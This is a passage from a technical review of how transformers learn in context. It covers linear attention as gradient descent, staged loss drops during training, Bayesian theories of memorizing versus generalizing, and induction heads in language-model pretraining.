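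where $(1.5, 0.5)$ is the average of $y_i x_i$. A single step now recovers the hidden vector exactly. For the first prompt, the ideal matrix simply multiplies everything by 2, which is why a step size of 2 worked.

A layer of linear attention can store such a matrix in its key and query weights, but it cannot compute a new one for each prompt. With the matrix above, it would answer the first prompt with $-1$. Training therefore has to settle on one matrix that works well on average. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out which matrix is best. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, the best layer multiplies the gradient in that direction by

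$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

With variances of 1 and 0.25 and 20 examples per prompt, the factors are about 0.90 and 3.1, while the exact inverses are 1 and 4. The best layer takes smaller steps because a short prompt gives only a rough estimate of how the inputs vary, and the factors approach the exact inverses as prompts get longer. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves a related result, that a single layer of linear attention cannot do better than one step of gradient descent.

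### What trained layers compute

Training may not find the weights that a proof shows to be optimal, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples of ten numbers. They compared it with one step of plain gradient descent at the best step size. The two made almost the same predictions, and both got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. They then rescaled the trained weights and averaged them with the hand-built ones, and the resulting layer worked as well as either. Averaging the weights of two different mechanisms would probably have made the layer perform worse, so this result is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the matching predictions are.

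The match is looser in more realistic networks. Transformers with two or five layers did better than two or five steps of plain gradient descent. Their behaviour fitted a variant that also transforms the inputs at every layer,

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt. This shrinks the directions in which the current inputs vary most, so deeper networks can adapt to the prompt in a way that one layer cannot. For the five-layer network, however, averaging the weights no longer worked. Adding softmax and layer normalization, a rescaling step in standard transformers, also weakened the match.

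When inputs and answers were in separate tokens, which is closer to ordinary text, a two-layer network reached the accuracy of one gradient step, not two. Just before its performance jumped, the first layer started to combine each token with its neighbour. This layer seems to do the same preparatory work as a previous-token head in an induction circuit, leaving only the second layer to perform the gradient step.

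### Why the loss stays flat and then drops

In linear attention, the output depends on the product of a value weight and a key-query weight. The simplest version has one number for each, $a$ and $b$, with a best product of 1:

$$L = \tfrac12(1-ab)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab).$$

These equations treat training as continuous, which is accurate when the learning rate is small. If $a$ and $b$ start equal, they stay equal, and their product $s = ab$ follows the *logistic equation*, which also describes a population that grows until it fills its habitat:

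$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(1-s).$$

From a small positive starting value $s_0$, the product reaches one half at time $t = \frac12\ln\frac{1-s_0}{s_0}$, which is 4.6 for $s_0 = 10^{-4}$ and 9.2 for $s_0 = 10^{-8}$. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 in both cases. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the plateau without slowing the drop.

During the plateau, the product grows about 7.4-fold per unit of time but is still too small to affect the loss much. The loss drops when the product becomes large enough, and no separate event triggers the drop. The plateau comes from the multiplication, as in Singh and colleagues' three-factor model of induction circuits. If the model learned $s$ directly, as a single number, the equation would be $ds/dt = 1-s$ and the loss would start to fall immediately.

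### One drop or a staircase

The way the weights in a real attention head multiply together affects the shape of the loss curve. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of writing the same layer. The first merges the key and query matrices into one, as many theorists do because only their product affects the output. The second trains the two matrices separately, as real transformers do.

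With merged matrices, training has only two kinds of fixed point. One is at zero, where the model has learned nothing, and the other is the best solution. Small starting weights put the model near zero, where the gradient is tiny, and the time it takes to escape grows logarithmically as those weights shrink. The loss then drops abruptly, once, as in the two-number example.

With separate matrices, each contribution to the output is a product of a value weight, a key vector and a query vector. If the inputs have $D$ numbers and each head has one key-query pair, there are now $2^D$ resting points, one for each set of the inputs' principal components that the model might have learned. From small initial weights, training visits only $D+1$ of these points. The model learns the component with the largest variance first, then the next largest, and so on. All but the last point visited are *saddles*,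 where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction, so researchers call this pattern *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*.

In one simulation, the inputs had four directions with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For very long prompts, the theory predicts that each drop reduces the loss by the variance of the direction just learned, so the loss falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and finally 0. The simulation used prompts of 31 examples, and its plateaus matched the theory's predictions for that length. The time needed to learn a direction with variance $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, so the weakest direction takes about 16 times as long as the strongest.

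A model on one of the middle steps can partly learn from its context. It does *principal component regression*, fitting the examples using only the directions learned so far. In the earlier example, the hidden vector is $(2,-1)$ and the new input is $(1,1)$. If the inputs vary more along the first coordinate, a model given a long prompt answers about 0 before the first drop, 2 after it, and the correct 1 after the second.

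Both versions reach the same solution, so a trained model's final behaviour does not show which path it took. The number of clear plateaus in the loss curve also depends on how many key-query pairs each head has. The pairs in a head share a value weight, so once that weight has grown, the remaining pairs learn quickly. With eight directions, the loss curve had eight clear plateaus when each head had one pair, four when each had two pairs, and two when each had four pairs.

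Zhang and colleagues also found that the loss fell in one drop or several, as the theory predicts, when they restored the softmax. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus, and the largest removed them, so that the loss decayed smoothly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that practical starting weights often lie between those that give clear plateaus and those that give none. A language model's loss may therefore fall in indistinct steps or without steps, even if the model learns some directions before others.

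### An exact solution, and a search for its signs in other models

*Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (Mainali and Teixeira, 2025) completely solves a related case, in which the answers are vectors instead of single numbers, and the inputs and all the tasks share the same principal directions. The training equations then split into one logistic equation for each direction, of the same form as the one above. A direction with half the variance takes roughly four times as long to learn.

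Their model's loss falls in stages even though its key and query weights are merged, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a single drop. The results differ because of the tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' task, the answer is one number, so all the directions in a head share a value weight and start growing together. In the other task, the answer is a vector, and each direction has its own value weight and must grow away from zero separately.

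Mainali and Teixeira then looked for similar stages in transformers they could not solve. They used the *effective rank* of a weight matrix, which estimates how many directions the matrix really uses. If $p_i$ is the share of the $i$-th singular value (the matrix's strength along one direction) in the total, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four equal singular values give 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. If a model learns its strongest directions first, this number should fall as those directions grow and rise again as the others catch up.

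In softmax transformers with two to four attention layers and no other layer types, the effective rank dipped around the time in-context learning appeared, most clearly in the key-query matrices. In a one-layer model of the same kind, which failed at the task, the effective rank of the matrices that determine what a head writes rose steadily. The result fits the theory, but it is a correlation, and other changes during training could also cause a dip.

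A second measure, *subspace distance*, is the smallest error possible when approximating the final matrix with a linear transformation of the current one. It settled early in these models, often before in-context learning appeared, so training may have fixed the directions before their strengths. In a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, it settled only when the model began solving new problems correctly, long after it had fitted its training examples. Mainali and Teixeira suggest tracking their measures during training to decide when to test a model for new abilities. That could work for effective rank, but not for subspace distance, which can't be computed without the final weights.

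### Learning from a limited number of prompts

Zhang and colleagues' main equations average over an endless supply of tasks, so memorizing any one task gains the model nothing. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, gave exact equations for a finite training set. They merge the key and query matrices and fix the value matrix, which leaves a prediction that is linear in the trained weights $\sigma$. Training then follows

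$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = -A\sigma + b,$$

where $A$ and $b$ depend only on the training prompts and the strength of weight decay. Along each principal direction of $A$, the weights approach their final value exponentially, at a rate equal to the corresponding eigenvalue. The researchers can therefore calculate the training and test errors of one particular run at any moment.

With inputs of ten numbers, the model has 110 trainable weights. When trained on 10 prompts, it fitted them almost perfectly, but its error on new tasks rose during training. With 100 prompts, the error on new tasks fell throughout training. Ten prompts are too few to constrain 110 weights, so many settings of the weights fit the training data without solving regression in general.

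This resembles the task-diversity threshold, but the set-up is different. Each of Bai and Huang's tasks appears in only one prompt, so adding a task also adds data, whereas each of Raventós and colleagues' tasks supplied many prompts. Fixing the value weights also limits what the linear equation can explain. No two trained weights multiply each other, so the model cannot produce the long plateaus that come from such a product. The equation explains how too few prompts lead to memorization, but not why in-context learning often appears suddenly.

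### Context as a temporary weight change

All these results depend on linear attention or on regression. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a result that holds for any kind of attention and any prompt. They consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output for a token on its own and $A(C,x)$ the output when context $C$ comes before it. The block gives exactly the same output without the context if one adds to $W$ the matrix

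$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\|A(x)\|^2}.$$

This follows in one line, since multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ gives $W(A(C,x) - A(x))$, which is exactly what the context added. Suppose that $W$ is the identity matrix and that the context changes the attention output from $(1,0)$ to $(1,2)$. Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W+\Delta W)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

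The update has rank one, so it affects inputs along only one direction. Blocks with residual connections also require a change to a bias vector. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position, later blocks and layer normalization. It confirms the extended result on regression and leaves language models for future work.

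This update describes what the context does to one token, and the model never computes it. A different token needs a different update. In the example, the update would have no effect on a token whose attention output is $(0,1)$, whatever effect the context should have had. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces a single set of weights for all inputs. In a one-layer transformer trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues approximated the many updates with a single one, fitted to up to 100 sample inputs, and it worked fairly well on new inputs.

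Dherin and colleagues also describe the sequence of updates, as the context grows token by token, as a form of gradient descent. But any sequence of changes $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$ can be written this way, because one can always choose a loss whose gradient is $-G_i$. They acknowledge this and say the changes are interesting because they measure the effect of each additional token. The theorem also holds for untrained transformers and for recurrent networks, which failed to learn in context in Chan and colleagues' experiments. So it cannot by itself explain why some networks learn from their context and others do not.

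In their experiments with a transformer trained on regression, the implicit updates pointed in similar directions to the updates from fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples, and both reduced the test error similarly. When a recurrent layer replaced attention, the implicit updates did not stabilize as the prompt grew.

### From "can implement" to "language models do this"

A transformer's architecture allows it to carry out gradient descent, but whether a language model does so depends on the weights it learns from text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that evidence that transformers can do this offers little support for the claim that language models do. The transformers in the regression studies were trained only on sequences of examples from the kind of task they were later tested on, whereas language models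 train on text that rarely has this form.

Some of their other objections are weaker. One is that, at the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, the hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the real matrices have far fewer. This rules out the literal construction but not the algorithm, because only the products of the weight matrices matter, and expressing the same calculation in different coordinates would fill in the zeros. Another objection is that the construction needs the factor $1/n$, but the number of examples, $n$, varies between prompts. Softmax attention may partly solve this, since it averages automatically.

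The order of the examples is a more serious problem. Gradient descent on the average error over all examples gives the same result in any order, and so does the formula for linear attention. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders, and its output probabilities changed. *Order Matters* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that reordering the examples alone can change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Language models therefore do not carry out exactly this algorithm. They might still do something similar in which order matters, either by giving some positions more weight or by taking one step per example.

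Shen and colleagues also compared prompting LLaMA-7B with fine-tuning it on the same examples. The two changed the model's output probabilities differently, and the differences depended on the data set and the number of examples. This counts against the idea that a prompt works like a short round of fine-tuning. It does not contradict Dherin and colleagues, whose exact update differs from token to token and need not resemble the result of fine-tuning. It also does not directly test von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis that gradient descent acts on a small implicit model within the activations, not on the language model's own weights.

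Newer constructions leave the same gap. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) studies prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. It proves that attention can combine these answers in a way that resembles REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in larger models. A direct test would have to find the weights of an implicit model in a language model's activations, check that they change with each example as gradient descent predicts, and show that altering them changes the language model's answer.

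## Theory: training as a Bayesian choice between strategies

The equations for gradient descent become very hard to solve for networks much larger than a single attention layer. Another kind of theory leaves out individual weight updates and uses Bayes' rule to determine which strategy an ideal learner would prefer, given its data and limitations. The learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the *prior*), multiplies it by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the *posterior*. Researchers apply the rule at two levels. Within a prompt, the hypotheses are tasks and the data are the examples. During training, the hypotheses are strategies, such as memorizing and generalizing, and the data are the training sequences.

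### The prompt as evidence about a hidden topic

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked at the level of the prompt. They assume that every training document has a hidden topic, which determines which words tend to follow which. In short biographies, for example, a nationality often follows a name. To predict the later parts of a document, a model must infer its topic from the earlier parts. The same skill works on a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie. The examples are evidence for the biography topic, so the model answers "Polish". An ideal model averages over topics:

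$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{topics}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{topic, prompt})\; p(\text{topic} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Prompts do not look like documents, which makes the topic harder to infer. A real biography continues from nationality to occupation, not to another person's name, so each jump between examples is unlikely text and may count as evidence for the wrong topic. Xie and colleagues proved that the ideal model still converges on the best answer as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more evidence for the right topic than a jump can take away. Suppose the odds start even and each example is ten times as likely under the right topic as under a rival. If each jump favours the rival by a factor of 4, the odds on the right topic grow 2.5-fold per example and reach about 98 to 1 after five, but if the factor is 20, they halve with each example.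 Longer examples help because the inputs also carry evidence about the topic.

They tested this on artificial text with five topics and about ten million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but not when all the training text had the same topic or when the transitions between tokens were random. The models also failed on prompts from topics they had never seen, which the proof does not cover because it assumes that the prompt's topic occurred in training. The ideal model is a memorizing predictor, so this theory explains how a model recognizes a familiar task but not how it learns a new one.

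Recurrent networks did better than transformers on this text, reaching 96% accuracy in one setting where the largest transformer reached 85%. In Chan and colleagues' experiments with handwritten characters, recurrent networks never learned to use the context. Xie and colleagues suggest that their text suits recurrent networks because the process that generates it also works step by step.

### A choice between memorizing and generalizing

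A theory with a single ideal predictor cannot explain why a network generalizes for a while and then starts to memorize. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues therefore applied Bayes' rule to training as well (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). They trained small transformers in three settings, with 4 to 4,096 tasks.

| Setting | One task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
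|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | An urn with its own mix of balls | Works out which training urns fit the draws | Counts the balls drawn and adds one to each count |
| Regression | A hidden vector | Works out which training vectors fit the examples | Ridge regression |
| Classification | An item with a label of 0 or 1 | Recalls the label of the most similar training item | Copies the label of the most similar item in the context |

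After a short initial period, they describe a network's prediction as a mixture of the two predictors:

$$p = \sigma(\eta)\, p_{\text{mem}} + \big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\, p_{\text{gen}}, \qquad \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

The number $\eta$ is the *log-odds* of memorizing. At $\eta = 0$ the predictors have equal weight. In the earlier urn example, after two red balls, the memorizing predictor gave the next red a probability of 0.87 and the generalizing predictor gave it 0.75, so the mixture at equal odds gives

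$$0.5 \times 0.87 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.81.$$

At $\eta = 1$, memorizing has a weight of 0.73 and the mixture gives 0.84.

The central formula says how the log-odds depend on the number of training steps $N$ and the number of tasks $D$:

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\Delta L(D)$ is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. It is positive because memorizing is optimal on those tasks, but it shrinks as $D$ grows and the two sets of predictions converge. The second term stands for $\ln 2\,(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta})$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes each predictor. A memorizing program must contain a table of all the tasks, so its length grows with $D$. The researchers fit the remaining parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$,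 to the network's predictions.

The first term is based on assuming that loss falls as a power of training time, $L(N) \approx L(\infty) + A/N^{\alpha}$. Because loss is a negative log-probability, $N$ sequences would shift an ideal learner's log-odds by $N\,\Delta L$. A network learns less from each further step, and the sum of $1/n^{\alpha}$ over $N$ steps grows roughly as $N^{1-\alpha}$, so $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ replaces $N$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a hundred times as many steps provide only ten times as much evidence. Replacing $N$ in this way is a reasonable analogy, but it does not follow from the equations of gradient descent.

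The second term is based on the assumption that networks are biased toward simple solutions, with a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K^{\beta}}$. If $\beta$ were 1, each extra bit of program would halve the prior. Wurgaft and colleagues found that this penalizes complexity far more than real networks do, so the formula needs $\beta$.

Early in training there is little evidence, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. As evidence accumulates, the lower loss of memorizing outweighs its complexity, and in-context learning fades. With more tasks, memorizing is more complex and has a smaller loss advantage, so the switch comes later.

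### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the formula with 72 sets of 11 training runs. The sets differed in context length, task size or network width. For each set, they fitted the three numbers on 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $D$ and kept the rest for testing. In regression, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions. Its mean agreement with their predictions was 0.92 in classification, and its rank correlation with them was 0.97 in the urn setting. Park and colleagues' earlier mixture for Markov chains needed separate weights for every combination of $N$ and $D$, which would have required over 900 fitted numbers for many of these sets.

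The formula also gives the time $N^*$ at which memorizing takes over. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives $\gamma (N^*)^{1-\alpha}\Delta L = \Delta K^{\beta}$, so

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$ and adding tasks doubles the complexity term and halves the difference in loss, the fraction quadruples and the takeover comes 16 times later. In the urn setting, the takeover time grew faster than the number of urns. Testing this with 256 and 512 urns took runs of 2 million and 10 million steps, and the last two takeovers came later than predicted.

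Those runs also used a learning rate that fell over time. With a constant rate, some networks stopped partway towards memorizing, although the formula predicts that they should have continued. In regression, lowering the rate over time fixed this when the rate had first risen to its peak over 500 steps, but not when it had risen over 5,000. An ideal Bayesian learner would have no learning rate, so real training follows the formula only approximately.

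The urn networks have one layer, so they cannot contain an induction circuit, but they still generalize first and memorize later. So fading does not require the interaction that Singh and colleagues call coopetition, although that interaction can explain fading in their two-layer network.

### Estimating complexity by compressing files

No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for an arbitrary task. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by writing each predictor in Python, compressing the code together with any numbers it has to store, and taking the smallest result from four compression programs. This measures how complex a strategy is for a computer, which may differ from how hard it is for a transformer to learn.

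The difference mattered in three of the classification conditions, where there were few items to memorize. The two programs compressed to about the same size, but the networks strongly favored memorizing. The researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five in these conditions, which improved the fit. This correction is a significant weakness because it means compressed size did not correctly predict which strategy would be simpler for a network.

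The fitted values also reflect effects that the theory does not predict. Wider MLPs memorized more, and the fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially with width. The formula can describe this as a weaker penalty on complexity, but it could not have predicted the size of the effect before the networks were trained.

Another limitation is that the formula allows only two strategies. At $N = 0$ it therefore predicts that the network generalizes, although an untrained network can do nothing useful. Wurgaft and colleagues apply the formula only after the mixture starts to match the network well, using a cut-off they chose by judgement. They expect their method to extend to Park and colleagues' Markov-chain task, which has four strategies, but have not tested it there. They also fitted the formula only to predictions on training tasks, so it does not directly predict how a network will do on new ones.

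### What very long training does

According to the formula, training on any finite number of tasks eventually favors memorizing, because $\Delta L$ is above zero and the evidence comes to outweigh any difference in complexity. This may take far too long for any experiment. Raventós and colleagues had concluded that above their task-diversity threshold, further training brings networks closer to the generalizing predictor. Gibson and colleagues had estimated a number of Markov chains above which networks never return to memorizing.

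The conflict with Raventós and colleagues is partly about measurement. They looked at how far a network's predictions were from ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues use a *relative distance*, which is 0 when the network $h$ matches the generalizing predictor $G$ and 1 when it matches the memorizing predictor $M$:

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right).$$

Suppose the two predictors are 0.25 apart. During training, the network's distance from $G$ falls from 0.10 to 0.08, and its distance from $M$ falls from 0.30 to 0.20. The network has moved closer to $G$, as Raventós and colleagues would report, but its relative distance has risen from 0.10 to 0.26. Wurgaft and colleagues found this pattern in regression with 256 and 512 tasks. They expect such networks to eventually move away from ridge regression, as those with 64 tasks did, but they stopped training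 after 100,000 steps.

They call this result a refutation, which seems too strong. Raventós and colleagues' thresholds were all above 2,000 tasks, and they also saw models move away from ridge regression at lower diversity. The two studies used different networks, so their task counts are not directly comparable, but a drift at 512 tasks is weak evidence about what happens with many thousands.

The disagreement with Gibson and colleagues is more fundamental. They attribute their threshold to a lack of room for more chains. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula penalizes complexity but doesn't cap it, so enough evidence can justify a table of any size. A real network has a fixed number of weights, so some limit is plausible. A network with room for only some of its tasks could drift towards the memorizing predictor and then stop, which would be consistent with both sets of results. Neither group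 has tested this.

### Measuring complexity from the weights

*Singular learning theory*, developed largely by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, measures a solution's complexity by how much the network's weights can change around it without raising the loss. Many settings of the weights produce the same predictions. If the weights around a solution can change a lot, more nearby settings fit the data, and the solution gets a larger share of the posterior.

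Take a network with one weight $w$ and $n$ training examples. If the average loss near the solution is $w^2$, the solution's share is proportional to

$$\int e^{-n w^2}\,dw \;\propto\; n^{-1/2}.$$

If the loss is $w^4$, which is much flatter near zero, the share is proportional to $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 examples, these factors are 1/100 and 1/10. The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the *local learning coefficients* $\lambda$ of the two solutions. A weight adds 1/2 to $\lambda$ if the loss grows quadratically as the weight moves away from its best value, and adds nothing if it has no effect on the loss, so $\lambda$ works like a count of the weights a solution uses.

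Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used this theory to explain why ridge regression appears and then fades. Leaving out smaller terms, the log-odds of memorizing after $n$ examples are

$$n\,(\ell_{\text{gen}} - \ell_{\text{mem}}) - (\lambda_{\text{mem}} - \lambda_{\text{gen}})\ln n,$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss. This has the same form as Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, with evidence on one side and complexity on the other. If memorizing has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and a coefficient that is higher by 10, the generalizing solution is preferred up to about 9,100 examples.

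Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on up to 32,768 regression tasks. Transformers trained on 128 tasks or fewer ended up memorizing them, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. To compare whole training runs, they applied principal component analysis to the predictions of all the checkpoints on the same 512 sequences. The second component separated ridge regression from memorizing, although the analysis used no information about either predictor. The paths of the training runs bent further towards ridge regression as the number of tasks approached the threshold between the two outcomes.

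They then estimated $\lambda$ for each finished network by making many small random changes to its weights and measuring the average rise in loss. For networks that memorized, $\lambda$ grew with the number of tasks and overtook that of the ridge-regression networks at about the task diversity where fading began, as the explanation requires. Above 32 tasks it unexpectedly stopped growing, possibly because these networks only partly implement the memorizing predictor.

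This way of measuring complexity needs no separate computer program, but it works only for a network that has already been trained. The theory describes a Bayesian learner that receives more and more examples, so applying it to gradient descent means treating training time like the number of examples, which nobody has justified in general. Carroll and colleagues' version also implies that networks should always stop using ridge regression eventually, yet their networks above the threshold never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning, but leave the question open.

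### A Bayesian theory of previous-token heads

In June 2026, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, applied Bayesian theory to a single part of the induction circuit, the previous-token head, which they call a copy head. They studied one attention layer trained to output, at every position, the token before it. The tokens were random. By averaging over all the weights that produce the same attention pattern, the researchers obtained a posterior over the patterns themselves. Because of the symmetry of the task, they could describe a pattern with two numbers:

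$$\text{attention} = c_1\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{L} + c_G\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{L}}.$$

Here $L$ is the sequence length. The matrix of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, attends equally to every position, and $S$ attends only to the previous position. A previous-token head has a large $c_G$.

In ordinary softmax attention, the preferred pattern stayed close to uniform up to about 300 training sequences, then jumped to copying. Near that point, each pattern is better than any similar one, and the jump happens when copying becomes better than uniform attention. Physicists call this a *first-order phase transition*, like the freezing of water. Linear attention changed more gradually. With 20 sequences the layer contributed nothing, and with 100 it attended equally to all positions. The copying pattern began to appear at about 300 sequences and was sharp by 800.

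The theory predicts that a softmax layer needs a number of sequences roughly proportional to $L(\ln L)^2$. Networks trained with Adam, a standard optimizer, matched the predicted boundary across a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. For linear attention, the researchers counted only the runs that reached the best solution, so the match describes the best outcome of training rather than the typical one.

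Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying in softmax attention appears without any warning signal. But their evidence comes from comparing separate networks trained on different amounts of data, and successive checkpoints of a single run could behave differently. In Gibson and colleagues' analysis, attention to the previous token grows slowly long before the loss drops. Zhang and colleagues found sudden drops in the loss while training linear attention, which changes gradually in Lavie and colleagues' comparison. Their task also rewards the layer directly for copying, whereas a language model has to develop previous-token heads while learning to predict the next token.

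### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues called their networks with high task diversity "non-Bayesian" because they did not match the memorizing predictor. But they did match ridge regression, which is the Bayesian answer if task vectors are drawn from a normal distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian if one assumes a preference for simplicity and diminishing returns from training. This is reasonable, but researchers who can choose the prior after seeing the results can describe almost any behaviour as Bayesian, so a real test requires fixing the prior in advance.

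*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) draws new parameters for every training sequence, so there is no fixed set of tasks to memorize. The only predictor that minimizes the training loss is then the Bayesian one that uses the distribution the parameters were drawn from but isn't given their values in the current sequence. In the simplest case, one transformer was trained on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any bias. On the first kind of coin, the first transformer's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

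Other tests used sequences unlike those in training. In one, each token had stood for a pair of symbols from two independent Markov chains during training, and the researchers then shuffled which token stood for which pair. A Bayesian predictor that still uses the old pairing can never fully recover. After 1,024 tokens, its loss was 2.299 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the true source, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits higher. In another test, the researchers replaced both chains partway through a sequence. Theory predicted an extra loss of 0.345 bits, and they measured 0.350. A transformer that predicted well for some other reason would be unlikely to make errors so close in size to the Bayesian predictor's, so these results are stronger evidence than a good match on data like that used in training.

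The match also depends on the network's size and training. When the pairing changed from sequence to sequence and the transformer had to discover it, two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer networks trained on four times as many sequences came close to the ideal predictor, with an excess loss of 0.040 bits compared with the ideal's 0.038.

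Even a perfect match between predictions may not show what a network assumes. Suppose one learner believes that every urn is half red, and another believes that half of all urns are entirely red and the rest entirely blue. Both give the first ball a 50% chance of being red. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, tell such learners apart by having the model generate many long sequences and measuring the share of red in each. The first learner's sequences would all be about half red, and the second's would be entirely red or entirely blue. Starting from an empty prompt recovers the model's prior, and starting from some observed draws recovers its posterior. For a small transformer trained with a uniform prior, the recovered prior and posterior were both close to the exact answers. The researchers also found the task-diversity threshold and the fading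 of generalization with this method, so neither is just a product of comparing predictions.

Their method requires that a sequence's probability depend only on how often each symbol, or each pair of neighbouring symbols, occurs. Language models do not meet this condition, since reordering the examples in a prompt can change their answers. That rules out a Bayesian learner that treats the examples as interchangeable, but not one that uses the order of the text, as the ideal model in Xie and colleagues' theory can. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends inference over hidden concepts to large language models. Researchers cannot compare these models with an exact Bayesian predictor, as Feder and Urbanke did with theirs, because nobody can write down the true prior for the text they learn from.

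## Language models during pretraining: the attention heads behind in-context learning

Small networks trained on artificial data can show which mechanisms are capable of in-context learning, but finding out which ones language models use requires checkpoints from training on ordinary text. In the first large study of such checkpoints, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Later researchers confirmed the early burst of copying that Olsson's team observed, but found that other heads matter more for few-shot tasks.

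### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and trained on about 10 billion tokens. Each had a checkpoint every 50 steps. The full-scale models had between 13 million and 13 billion weights but only about 15 checkpoints each, with the step count doubling from one checkpoint to the next.

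In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly, usually between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is only 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. The drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then hardly changed. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump where it fell more steeply than before or after. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

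Predictions changed most for tokens in repeated text. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after its first appearance. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, and an induction head would predict "Dursley" again.

### Moving the change and removing the heads

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, the researchers made them easier to form. An induction head normally relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In *smeared-key* models, each head instead mixes the key at every position $j$ with the key just before it:

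$$k'_j = w\,k_j + (1-w)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns its own $w$ between 0 and 1. If a text contains "Mira Voss" and later "Mira" again, a head with $w$ near 0 has the key for "Mira" at the position of "Voss", so it can find "Voss" without another layer. With this change, one-layer models improved suddenly, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and two-layer models improved earlier than usual. This is better evidence than timing alone, although smeared keys would also help any other mechanism that uses the previous token.

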